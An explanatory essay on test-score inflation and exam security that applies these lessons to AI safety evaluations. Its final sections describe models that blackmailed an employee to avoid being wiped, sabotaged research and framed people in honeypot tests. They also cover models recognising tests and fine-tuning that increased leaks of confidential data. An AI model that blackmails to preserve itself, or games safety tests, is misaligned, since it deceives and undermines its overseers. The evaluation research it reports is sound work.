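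Finally, a teacher can coach pupils on incidental features of the questions. Pupils might learn to add any two lengths and double the result, or to cross out 13 and 40 because test writers tend to include the sum and the product as wrong answers. Both tricks help with this question but fail if the shape is a triangle, or if the question gives the perimeter and asks for the width. According to Tes, a British education magazine that interviewed Koretz, coaching inflates scores when pupils do better than they would if those details were different.

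The boundaries are blurred in practice. A lesson on checking whether an answer is plausible is good math teaching and also helps pupils eliminate wrong options. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) therefore classifies forms of test preparation by their likely effect on whether a gain is meaningful, which a teacher's good intentions don't determine.

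### Gains in Texas, Chicago and Kentucky

Most later studies used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. NAEP is a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state, and its results have no direct consequences for those pupils or their teachers.

Texas was the most famous case. Pupils there had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), using standard deviations because the two tests have different scales. From 1994 to 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending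 on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, about the same as nationwide.

Fourth-grade math was a partial exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, much more than pupils nationally. TAAS gains were larger still, but they covered 1994 to 1998, so the comparison is rougher.

The two tests also differed on the reading gap between black and white fourth graders. On NAEP, the gap was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly larger than in 1994. On TAAS, it had narrowed to about half that size. Klein and colleagues think schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time preparing for TAAS, which would make the gap look smaller without helping those pupils to read.

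In a separate part of the study, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took three other tests a few weeks after TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these three tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on TAAS math had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average on the other math test, so it did little to predict which schools would do better on that test. Among individual pupils, the correlation was 0.46. Klein and colleagues decline to generalize from this result because they had not chosen the schools to represent Texas.

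From the 1996–97 school year, Chicago required pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached national norms in reading. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), the economist Brian Jacob used pupils' records to estimate what scores would have been without these rules. He found that actual scores in 2000 were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in math and 0.20 in reading. Other large Midwestern cities had no comparable rise.

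The audit test was a state exam that Chicago pupils also took. Their scores on it had been rising for years and, on the whole, did not jump when the new policy began. After adjusting for the earlier trend and for changes in schools and their pupils, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on state scores up to 1998. Eighth graders were a possible exception, particularly in reading. The published version of the study, *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005), therefore limits the finding of no improvement on the state exam to younger pupils.

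The state exam was not an ideal audit test either. Newspapers had used it to compare schools in the early 1990s, when Chicago paid little attention to the Iowa test. If teachers then shifted their preparation from the state exam to the Iowa test, a drop in earlier inflation of the state scores could have offset real gains in learning.

Jacob also examined which math questions pupils improved on between years when they took an identical form of the Iowa test. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, which the Iowa test emphasized, but by only 1.7 points on more complex skills. Pupils improved by almost 6 points on computation with fractions, but little or not at all on word problems with several steps. These results would be expected if teachers had shifted time toward computation. But state scores continued to rise in absolute terms,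 so other skills may not have suffered much.

Inflated scores and real improvement can occur in the same place, as they did in Kentucky. In the 1990s the state promised teachers money for better results on its new test, Education Week (1998) reported, and scores rose a great deal. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of this rise was real. Klein and colleagues list it among the studies that found inflation. It also found signs of reallocation, since elementary teachers had changed how much time they gave to math and science in each grade according to which subject the state tested there. In an earlier survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), teachers attributed their schools' first gains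 much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Hoff and Manzo (1999) reported that, in new NAEP results, Kentucky was one of only three states where fourth graders read significantly better in 1998 than in both 1992 and 1994, while the national average had hardly moved. One doubt about the gain was that Kentucky might have left too many pupils with disabilities out of the sample. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Kentucky had introduced many reforms together, so nobody can say how much the test contributed. But the result is a good reason to treat an inflated score as an exaggeration of progress that may still be partly real.

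### Predictable questions

Scores can rise if pupils see stolen questions before an exam. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013) asked whether content and formats that recur from year to year can allow scores to become inflated even without a leak.

The district that changed its test provides some of the best evidence that scores can rise without matching gains in learning even when pupils haven't memorized the questions. A few weeks after the district's own testing, about 135 pupils in each subject took a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kinds. If they had memorized the original questions, they should have done worse on the new ones, but their scores were within one month of their earlier results in every subject. Yet in math, other pupils in the same district scored six or seven months lower on Test C and on the test with rewritten questions. What pupils learned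 from preparing for Test B helped them with new questions of the same kind, but much less with other kinds.

This result comes from a small sample. Koretz and colleagues also point out that pupils may have tried less hard on a test that didn't count but benefited from having just taken a similar one, and these effects could have cancelled out. Still, the result suggests that a parallel form makes a poor audit test.

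Texas wrote new questions every year and published the old ones after each exam. The new questions closely resembled the old ones in content, terminology and graphics, so teachers could legally prepare pupils for questions nobody had seen yet. Some schools hired outside contractors to help raise scores. Klein and colleagues consider such narrow preparation a plausible cause of the gap between the state test results and NAEP, although they did not observe any lessons.

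Test makers have reasons to reuse the same topics and formats. Koretz told Tes that new tests are expensive and difficult to write. Repetition also helps keep results comparable, since a test with the same mix of topics and formats as last year's is more likely to be equally difficult. But this similarity also makes the next test easier for teachers to predict. NAEP reduces this problem by giving each pupil only a sample of a much larger set of questions, so the test as a whole can cover more of the subject.

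### Other explanations for the gaps

Critics have objected that an audit test may cover different content. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that nobody should be surprised if Texas pupils improved more on a test that follows the Texas curriculum than on a general national one. The objection is reasonable for the Texas study, which didn't compare the content of the two tests in detail. If a state decides that fractions matter more than geometry and its pupils get better at fractions, the policy has worked as intended.

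Koretz replies that matching a test to the curriculum doesn't prevent inflation. In a commentary for Education Week (2008), he describes an educator who saw no harm in teaching to the test because her state's test measured important skills. "Alignment is just reallocation by another name," he writes, and its effect also depends on how important the material is that the school now neglects. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, recommends redesigning tests and using several measures of achievement. Both sides have a point, because the meaning of a gain depends on what the score is supposed to show. A large gain on the Texas test may be good evidence that pupils learned what that test emphasized but poor evidence that they improved as much in math generally. The content objection has little force against the rewritten version of Test B, which covered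 the same material and still produced lower scores.

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. On average, state scores rose by about 0.045 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, a rate that would produce a gap of more than 0.2 after ten years. The difference varied a lot, and from 2011 to 2013 there was none. Older estimates were somewhat larger, at about 0.08 for 26 states between 2003 and 2005 and about the same for the four states that Jacob studied in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*. Reardon and colleagues say the overall pattern fits both score inflation and the possibility that state tests are closer to what schools teach.

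Another possible explanation is that pupils don't try as hard on a test without consequences. Klein and colleagues answer that low effort on NAEP should be about the same every year, so it would lower the scores without affecting the gains. In the district that changed its test, pupils did just as well on the parallel form, which didn't count either, so poor motivation is unlikely to explain the much lower scores on other tests.

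However, pupils' effort on the high-stakes test can change. In Chicago, after adjusting for question difficulty, the share of correct reading answers rose by 3.6 percentage points in the first fifth of the Iowa test and by 6.7 points in the last fifth. Jacob interprets this as pupils becoming more willing to keep working until the end. Extra guessing could account for at most 10 to 15 percent of the overall gains. Pupils who concentrate longer do earn their higher scores, but the improvement is a poor measure of how much better they read.

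Cheating and poor security could also produce a gap. Richard Phelps complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin and relies heavily on a study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. Outsiders cannot check that study for lax security. But its parallel-form result is evidence against teachers having drilled pupils on the actual questions, unless the teachers also had the other form. Jacob cites research showing that classroom cheating in Chicago increased substantially after the new policy but could explain only a very small part of the gains.

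### Audit items inside the ordinary test

A separate audit test leaves room for these arguments because pupils take it on a different day, with less at stake, and it often covers somewhat different content. Koretz and Anton Béguin (2010), in *Self-monitoring assessments for educational accountability systems*, proposed placing unfamiliar audit items inside the ordinary test. For the perimeter question, this could work as follows:

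1. The test maker looks through past tests for features that recur, such as perimeter questions that always show a rectangle with both sides labeled.
2. It writes audit items that require the same skill without the familiar features, such as finding the perimeter of an L-shape. It can also add items on neglected topics such as volume.
3. It mixes these items into the ordinary test, so pupils answer them with the same effort as the rest.
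4. It compares the gains on the two sets of items.

Suppose correct answers rise over three years from 60 to 75 percent on the ordinary items and from 50 to 55 percent on the audit items. The audit items were harder from the beginning, so the final 20-point gap would exaggerate the problem. The relevant figure is the 10-point difference in gains. Different audit items can also help identify the cause. A small gain on the L-shapes suggests coaching, and a small gain on volume suggests reallocation.

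The method requires new audit items every time, because teachers will add L-shapes to their lessons once they have seen them on a test. A test has room for only a few audit items, so the result may depend on the quirks of those questions. Giving different audit items to different pupils, as NAEP does with its questions, would help. The harder problem is that the test maker has to guess which features teachers are using. If pupils have learned a trick that nobody at the testing company has noticed, it may work on the audit items too, and the comparison will then underestimate the inflation.

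A team that trains a language model to be safe is in much the same position as these teachers. It knows from earlier tests roughly what the next one will contain, and its company judges its work partly by the results. It can teach the model to be honest, focus on the failures the test covers, or accidentally train the model to recognize the style of a synthetic prompt. Any of these can lower the measured failure rate, and the team may not know which one did. Unlike these teachers, the team also often writes the test.

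## Leaked and overused questions in high-stakes exams

Test scores can rise without a leak, as they did in Texas and in the district that changed its test. A leak is a simpler problem, because an examinee who has seen a question only has to remember the answer. Leaks became harder to prevent in the 1990s, when major exams moved to computers and began using the same questions on many days. Examiners developed ways to ration questions, detect leaks and cancel suspicious scores. Some of these methods may also work for language models.

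### Three breaches

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admissions exam for American graduate schools. Its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced a computerized version in November 1993. In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 expert test-takers to nine cities to memorize as many questions as possible. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, Kaplan said some questions came up often enough for it to reconstruct much of the test.

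*ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, uses court documents to explain why this was so easy. ETS had used a single bank of questions until September 1994 and a second one for the next three months. A year before the launch, two of its test developers had warned that a group of examinees might memorize parts of the bank and pool what they remembered. But ETS told the New York State Senate that it was using many banks at once.

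ETS learned of the problem only when Kaplan showed it parts of 200 questions. Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reported that ETS had no evidence that students had used the same method, but about 100,000 people were taking the exam by computer that year. ETS stopped computerized testing for the last week of December and, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It also planned to add more question banks and hundreds of questions.

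Kaplan and ETS disagreed about how serious the weakness was. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995), a Kaplan spokeswoman claims that anyone who took the exam twice in six months would know half the questions, while ETS sees no chance of cheating by memorization. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, later conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorizers could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage. ETS had meanwhile sued Kaplan for copying its questions. Kaplan settled by paying $150,000 and promising not to copy more questions, according to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998).

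By 2002 examinees themselves were sharing questions. ETS offered the computerized GRE six days a week and reused its questions, so people could post what they remembered for future examinees, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). Investigators found questions from live versions of the exam on Chinese and Korean websites. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reports that they also compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea.

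That comparison could show that something had gone wrong in a region, but not which examinees had cheated. ETS therefore changed the exam for everyone there. In *Paper-Based GRE General Test Returning to Parts of Asia* (2002), ETS announced that it was suspending the computerized exam from October and would offer a paper version in November 2002 and March 2003. The paper exam would not reuse any questions, according to South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*. Chinese students complained that ETS had branded them as cheats, and one said that most people prepared on their own.

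In January 2024, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE, 2024) announced that it was invalidating the scores of a group of examinees after finding anomalous results associated with Nepal. Its statement said that such patterns can indicate earlier access to secure exam content, but did not identify any leaked questions. MaroonMed's *Giri v. National Board of Medical Examiners (1:24-cv-00410)*, a page that follows the resulting lawsuit, puts the number at 832.

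In an FAQ that June, USMLE (2024) said that every flagged examinee had irregularities it would expect in fewer than 1 in 100 million cases under normal conditions. Each could retake an invalidated exam once for free. Anyone who failed the retake would be barred from the exam for three years, and anyone who failed again would be barred permanently. Even for those who passed, the transcript would always show the original result as "Score Not Available".

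Latika Giri, a doctor from Nepal, sued for discrimination. A judge refused to restore the scores in February 2024 and dismissed the suit in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) gives two reasons: the doctors had signed forms releasing their claims, and they had not stated a valid claim of discrimination. The judge could rule on these grounds without deciding whether the statistics were sound.

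### Why adaptive tests overuse their best questions

The computerized GRE was an adaptive test, in which a program chooses each question based on the examinee's earlier answers, so someone who does well gets harder questions. This makes a test shorter and more precise, because examinees aren't given questions that are too easy for them or so hard that they would have to guess.

The program usually picks the item that gives the most information about the examinee's ability. In a common statistical model of test answers, which ignores lucky guesses, that information is

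a² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the chance that the examinee answers correctly and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply that chance rises with ability. The product P × (1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so the program looks for items that the examinee is about equally likely to get right or wrong. Among these it strongly prefers items with high discrimination, since one with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1.

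Adaptive tests therefore draw on the same few excellent items for every examinee. The problem is worst at the start of the test, when the program has no information about any examinee and would give everyone the same first question unless its designers added some randomness. Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, note that most items in real adaptive programs are hardly ever used.

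Leaks also distort adaptive tests in a way that doesn't affect fixed paper tests. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) explains that an item becomes easier than its recorded difficulty when examinees know it in advance. After a correct answer, the program raises its estimate of the examinee's ability and chooses harder items. If the examinee has memorized those too, the estimate keeps rising.

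### The Sympson-Hetter method

The standard remedy dates from 1985, when J. Sympson and R. Hetter proposed limiting the share of examinees who see any one item. The method separates two events: the program selects an item as the best available, and the examinee actually gets it. The chance of the second is

P(given) = P(selected) × P(given once selected).

Take an item that the program would select for 60 percent of examinees, in an exam with a cap of 20 percent. The method works as follows:

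1. Before the exam goes live, the examiner simulates thousands of tests and finds that the program selects the item in 60 percent of them.
2. The examiner divides the cap by this rate. Since 20 ÷ 60 is one third, the item gets a control value of one third. Items that the program selects less often than the cap keep a value of 1.
3. In a live exam, whenever the program selects the item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is one third or less, the examinee gets the item.
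4. Otherwise the program sets the item aside for that examinee and repeats the draw with the next best one.

The item then reaches 20 percent of examinees, because 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The program had also selected it for another 40 percent, who now need a replacement. If one other item is next best for all of them, and the program was already selecting that item for 15 percent of examinees, its selection rate could rise to 55 percent. It would then need a control value of about 0.36. The examiner has to repeat the simulations until no item exceeds the cap, a process that van der Linden and Veldkamp call tedious and time-consuming.

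They propose adjusting the limits during the exam. Before each examinee starts, a random draw decides which items they may receive, and the program updates the odds based on each item's exposure so far. If an item has been available to everyone and 60 percent have received it, its chance of being available falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, again one third. In a study with items from the Law School Admission Test, this kept exposure on target with a negligible loss of accuracy.

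A cap on overall exposure can still leave an item overexposed within one group. A very hard item might be shown to every examinee in the top tenth by ability and to nobody else, which would give it an overall exposure rate of only 10 percent. Georgiadou and colleagues describe versions of the method that set a separate limit for each level of ability, and another approach that saves items with high discrimination for late in the test, when the program has a good estimate of the examinee's ability and can make better use of them.

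### How much two tests overlap

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, worked out how many items two examinees will share on average. If an item reaches a fraction r of a large group of examinees, the chance that two random members both get it is r². Adding r² over all the items gives the average number that two people share, and dividing by the length of the test turns this into a fraction:

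average overlap = (sum of r² over all items) ÷ L = (N/L)S² + L/N.

Here N is the number of items in the bank, L is the number in each test, and S² is the variance of the exposure rates. The formula applies to tests of fixed length.

With 500 items in the bank and 50 in each test, the average exposure rate must be 10 percent. If every item has exactly that rate, S² is zero and two tests share 10 percent of their items. If S is 0.15, the overlap is 10 × 0.0225 + 0.10, or 32.5 percent. This would happen, for example, if 100 items each reached 40 percent of examinees and the other 400 each reached 2.5 percent. Two examinees would then share about 16 of their 50 items instead of 5.

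The formula also shows why a cap works. If no item reaches more than 20 percent of examinees, the average overlap cannot exceed 20 percent, however unevenly the program uses the rest of the bank. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with 7,000 simulated tests of 20 items each, from a bank of 360 math items:

| How the program chose items | Highest exposure of any item | Items never used | Average overlap |
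|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most informative | 100% | 61% | 30% |
| The most informative, with a balanced mix of topics | 57% | 63% | 26% |
| The same mix, with a Sympson-Hetter cap of 20% | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| At random | 6% | 0% | 6% |

The cap cut the overlap by more than half, although one item slightly exceeded the cap. Adding items without a cap reduces the overlap much less. In another simulation that Chen and colleagues report, doubling the bank from 360 to 720 items reduced the overlap only from 37 to 34 percent, because the program still favored certain items. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, likewise argues that a larger bank alone cannot make such exams secure.

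The average overlap can also hide pairs of very similar tests. In the same simulation, a Sympson-Hetter cap of 10 percent reduced the average overlap in the smaller bank to about 10 percent, but the two most similar tests still shared 60 percent of their items. People of similar ability tend to get similar questions, so a friend from the same course may be a better source of leaked items than a random examinee.

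Organized groups are a bigger threat than pairs of friends. Suppose several people take the test, remember every question and pass them all on. If their tests are independent draws from the example bank, they will on average have seen the following share of the next person's questions:

| People who memorize their tests | All items equally exposed | 100 favorite items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32.5% |
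| 5 | 41% | 76% |
| 22, as many as Kaplan sent | 90% | 89% |

Equal exposure helps a lot against one friend who shares questions, but it is useless against 22 people who remember every question they see. A designer at ETS wrote before the Kaplan affair that no amount of exposure control could stop an organized group. A large question bank helps if the examiner also uses it evenly. With 5,000 equally exposed questions, the 22 people would have seen only about 20 percent of the next test.

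### Finding the questions that have leaked

An examiner can look for signs of a leak in how difficult each question is, how quickly people answer, and how similar their answers are. With each method, reducing false alarms means missing more leaks, and simple calculations show how common both errors can be.

An item that has leaked should become easier while the rest of the test stays the same. Suppose 400 people take an item, and their other answers predict that half of them will get it right. Chance alone produces a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. An examiner who flags the item at 57.5 percent, three typical errors above the prediction, will raise a false alarm about once in 740 checks. With 500 items checked monthly, that is about eight false alarms a year. If 10 percent of examinees know the answer in advance, the success rate rises to 55 percent, and the check has only about a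 16 percent chance of catching the leak. If 20 percent know it, the chance is about 84 percent.

Those rates hold only if the prediction is right. An item can also become easier because schools have started teaching the topic, which would add false alarms. A large leak can also go undetected. If examinees know most of the bank, their scores on the other items rise too, so the examiner expects them to do well and no single item stands out. ETS avoided this problem in 2002 by comparing whole countries.

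Response times can help because people who recognize a question often answer sooner. If an examiner flags any answer given faster than 95 percent of honest examinees would give it, an honest person will have two or three flagged answers on average in a 50-item test. If flags occurred independently, only about 3 honest people in 1,000 would have eight or more. But a fast reader is fast on every question, so the examiner first has to allow for each person's usual speed. Quick correct answers to questions that look too hard for the examinee are stronger evidence that the examinee had seen them before. A careful cheat can still avoid being flagged by waiting before answering.

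Answer patterns are most revealing when people choose the same wrong options, as they might if they had memorized the same faulty answer key. If two honest examinees miss the same 20 questions, each with four wrong options, and choose among those options at random, the chance that they pick the same one on at least 16 questions is about 1 in 2.6 million. But 10,000 examinees form about 50 million pairs, so if every pair had 20 such questions to compare, about 19 pairs would match this closely by chance.

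The assumption about random choices matters even more. If each question has one tempting wrong option that attracts 60 percent of the people who get it wrong, the chance of 16 matches rises to about 1 in 2,000. A model of honest behavior that omits this can be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. USMLE's threshold of 1 in 100 million is strict enough to allow for a great many comparisons, but it is only as reliable as the model of normal testing behind it. People who studied the same legitimate notes might give more similar answers than that model predicts. The threshold also doesn't measure how many cheaters the method misses.

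### When to retire a question

If live questions appear on a website, the examiner can retire them without statistical analysis. Most questions just accumulate exposure, though, and the examiner has to decide how much is too much. Georgiadou and colleagues describe a rule called freezing, in which the program stops using a question when its exposure rate exceeds a target and starts again when the rate has fallen. A study in their review found that freezing kept exposure at the target without an unacceptable loss of precision.

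Freezing an item lowers its exposure rate but not the number of people who have already seen it. If 300 of the first 1,000 examinees see an item, its rate is 30 percent. With a target of 20 percent, the program freezes the item until 1,500 people have taken the exam and then uses it again. A cap on the rate can also let many people see an item. In an exam with 100,000 examinees a year, like the computerized GRE of 1994, an item at 20 percent would reach 20,000 people.

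A safer rule would permanently retire an item after a set number of people had seen it or after a set time in use. The paper GRE that ETS offered in Asia followed the strictest version of this rule, using every question only once. This was less convenient for examinees, who could choose from two test dates instead of six days a week.

### What changes when the examinee is a language model

Questions become exposed differently in exams and in AI safety tests. An examinee can pass on a question, so each use of it adds another person who might leak it. A language model does not retain a question after the test or pass it to another model, so the question becomes exposed only when developers train a model on it or use it to choose a model.

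The Sympson-Hetter method is therefore poorly suited to AI safety tests. It would give different models different items, which makes their scores harder to compare, and it wouldn't prevent training on those items. It also wouldn't correct the bias from selecting the checkpoint with the best score. If several checkpoints are equally safe, the luckiest one looks safer than it is, whether or not they all answered the same items.

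A developer is also in a stronger position than the most organized group of examinees. It can record every prompt and response, compare results across all its models, and use what it learns in the next model. If each round of testing takes 50 random items from a bank of 500, the developer will have seen 10 percent of the bank after one round, about 41 percent after five and about 65 percent after ten. Examiners mix items at random because they don't know which examinees will talk to each other. A safety tester knows that one developer will see every item used, and would do better to divide the bank into ten tests with no shared items and use each once, so that every round contains only new items.

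The overlap formula is still useful for checking how quickly a tester is using up a bank, but the tester has to decide what counts as an item. Exams have a similar problem when several questions refer to one reading passage. Georgiadou and colleagues describe an extension of the Sympson-Hetter method that controls the exposure of shared material separately from that of the questions. Many safety test items also share a template. If 50 sycophancy prompts come from one template and each appears in only 2 percent of tests, the template could still appear in every test. The low exposure rate for each prompt would then be misleading, because training on the template can affect the answers to all 50.

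Exposure also lasts longer for models. Exam candidates eventually pass and leave, so a question that one group discussed may be new to people who take the exam ten years later. Developers often reuse training data, so a prompt that enters the data for one model can affect every successor. Freezing an item until its exposure rate falls therefore makes no sense for models. A tester should count exposure across a developer's series of models and permanently retire any item that has entered the training data for any of them.

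Methods for detecting leaked exam questions vary in how well they work for AI models. Response times are of little use, because a model's speed depends mainly on its hardware and the length of its answer. Similar answers are also weak evidence, since two versions of a chatbot may respond alike because they share most of their training. But a developer can search its own training data for test items, whereas ETS had to work from websites and score changes in 40 countries.

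The check for changes in difficulty transfers better. A tester can write new items that an earlier model fails as often as the old ones, then compare the latest model's failure rates on the two sets, much as Koretz and Béguin proposed for school tests. If failures have fallen from 30 to 3 percent on the old items but only to 20 percent on the new ones, the old items probably exaggerate the improvement. But a developer can calibrate items on only a few closely related models, while examiners have thousands of different people, so it is harder for the developer to tell whether the two sets are parallel forms.

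Exam methods don't help with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, because every examinee knows that they are taking an exam. A model trained on an exposed honeypot scenario may learn only to recognize the test, rather than learning the correct answer as a medical student would from a leaked question.

The USMLE retake avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to find out how the first score became unreliable. The program can invalidate a score without accusing the examinee of misconduct, which it handles separately as "irregular behavior". A safety tester who distrusts a very good result could likewise set it aside and retest the model with new items from new templates, even if nobody can show that the developer trained on the old ones.

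## Experiments that train a model near the test and then test it elsewhere

Researchers train a model on situations close to a safety test, then give it both that test and a very different one to see whether the training also improves its behavior in other situations. Keeping test questions secret or retiring them does not show this. Most of the recent experiments study agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a command line to work through a task in many steps.

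### Training on imitation honeypots

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then tried to train this kind of behavior out of its models.

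The main measure was the average rate of misbehavior on three honeypot tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Anthropic had finished the model's initial training before it published the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have been trained on accounts of it.

The team began by training the model on examples close to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The team collected responses, used a language model to remove every transcript in which the AI chose the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). Although the training scenarios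 were very similar to the test, misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

Better responses made a much larger difference. To generate them, the team added instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before a conversation starts. The most successful instructions described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The team deleted the instructions before training the model on the responses.

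Two published excerpts show how the responses differ. In one, written without extra instructions, an AI that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but spends most of its answer on why the rival is unsafe. In the other, the AI says that changing performance data would falsify records, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but the second explains why the tempting option would be wrong. Training on responses of the second kind cut misbehavior to about 3 percent. The team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Training on 85 million tokens of the second kind of response cut the rate to about 1 percent.

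The honeypot training did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior than the honeypot tests. In the earlier formula, the improvement on situations like the test (g) was large, and the improvement elsewhere (h) was close to zero. A developer with only the honeypot tests would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

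### Advice for people facing dilemmas

The team got better results from data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, the user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, while the AI only gives advice. In a randomly chosen example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network before a human approves them. Claude declines to recommend a number, suggests ways to speed up human approval, and says operations staff and company leaders should take part in the decision.

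Claude produced the data in several steps, guided by Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave:

1. Claude reads the constitution and a summary of the behavior that worries the team, which is a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. It lists the relevant principles.
2. For each principle it invents several types of prompt and a scenario for each, then drafts a system prompt and a message from the user.
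3. It reviews the draft and rewrites it, removing unnatural habits such as users who introduce themselves by name.
4. It answers the message, with the relevant part of the constitution in its system prompt.
5. A new instance of Claude compares the conversation with that part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to follow it more closely.

Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior on the honeypot tests to about 1 percent, as did training on 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. On an older version of the automated assessment, the model trained on advice also scored better overall for misaligned behavior than the original Sonnet 4 and two models trained on different amounts of honeypot data.

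The team also ran ablations, which leave out one part of a method to see how much it contributes. When they didn't rewrite the prompts, misbehavior rose only to 2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When they didn't rewrite the answers, it rose to 19 percent, almost as high as without any extra training.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|
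| None | 22% |
| Imitation honeypots, with bad behavior filtered out | 15% |
| Imitation honeypots, with answers that discuss the ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, with every step | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

### Distance from the test and quality of the answers

The quality of the answers affected the honeypot scores far more than the kind of situation did. With the weaker answers, misbehavior was 15 percent after training on honeypot data and 19 percent after training on advice. With the best answers, it fell to about 1 percent with either kind of data. The honeypot scores therefore don't support the idea that training generalizes only when the data are unlike the test, even though these results may seem to show that.

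The case for advice therefore rests on the automated assessment, but the two models compared there differed in more than one way. The advice data were less like the honeypots, and their answers had also gone through a final rewriting step that the team does not describe using on the honeypot data. It would help to separate these causes if the team rewrote the honeypot answers in the same way and also ran the assessment on the model trained on unrewritten advice. If a model trained on the rewritten honeypot answers did equally well in the assessment, answer quality would be the better explanation.

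The format of the data could also matter. The advice data consist of ordinary conversations with a user. If the automated assessment also contains many such conversations, the advice data may have been closer to it than the honeypot data were, despite being further from the honeypot tests.

Another experiment, in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026), supports the title's claim. Dixit fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented records of agents at work. Some of the agents did harmful things, such as slowing down another program to free up computing power. In a test similar to Anthropic's, the model leaked confidential information in 4.6 percent of runs before this training and 24.9 percent after. When Dixit had another model delete every harmful step from the records before training, the rate was still 24.6 percent. Training on records generated without harmful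 steps from the beginning led to a rate of 15.5 percent.

The model had evidently learned something from the rest of the records. The same might be true of Anthropic's filtered honeypots, where the filter checked only that the AI had not done what the honeypot tempted it to do. The comparison is loose, because the filtered honeypots reduced misbehavior somewhat while Dixit's filtered records increased it, and Dixit had asked for harmful actions when generating the records. Dixit also warns that the main tests used single prompts, so different wording could change the rates.

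The advice data were not fully independent of the honeypot tests either. They were produced starting from a description of the failure that those tests measure, so the two share a category of failure, though not a template. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many datasets and compared them by their honeypot scores. Chance may have made the best dataset's score look slightly better than it should, but it could hardly account for a fall from 22 to 1 percent. The greater danger is that the team chose methods that suit these three tests in particular. The automated assessment gives some protection against this, but it is only one test, and the same company built the models, the training data and both kinds of test.

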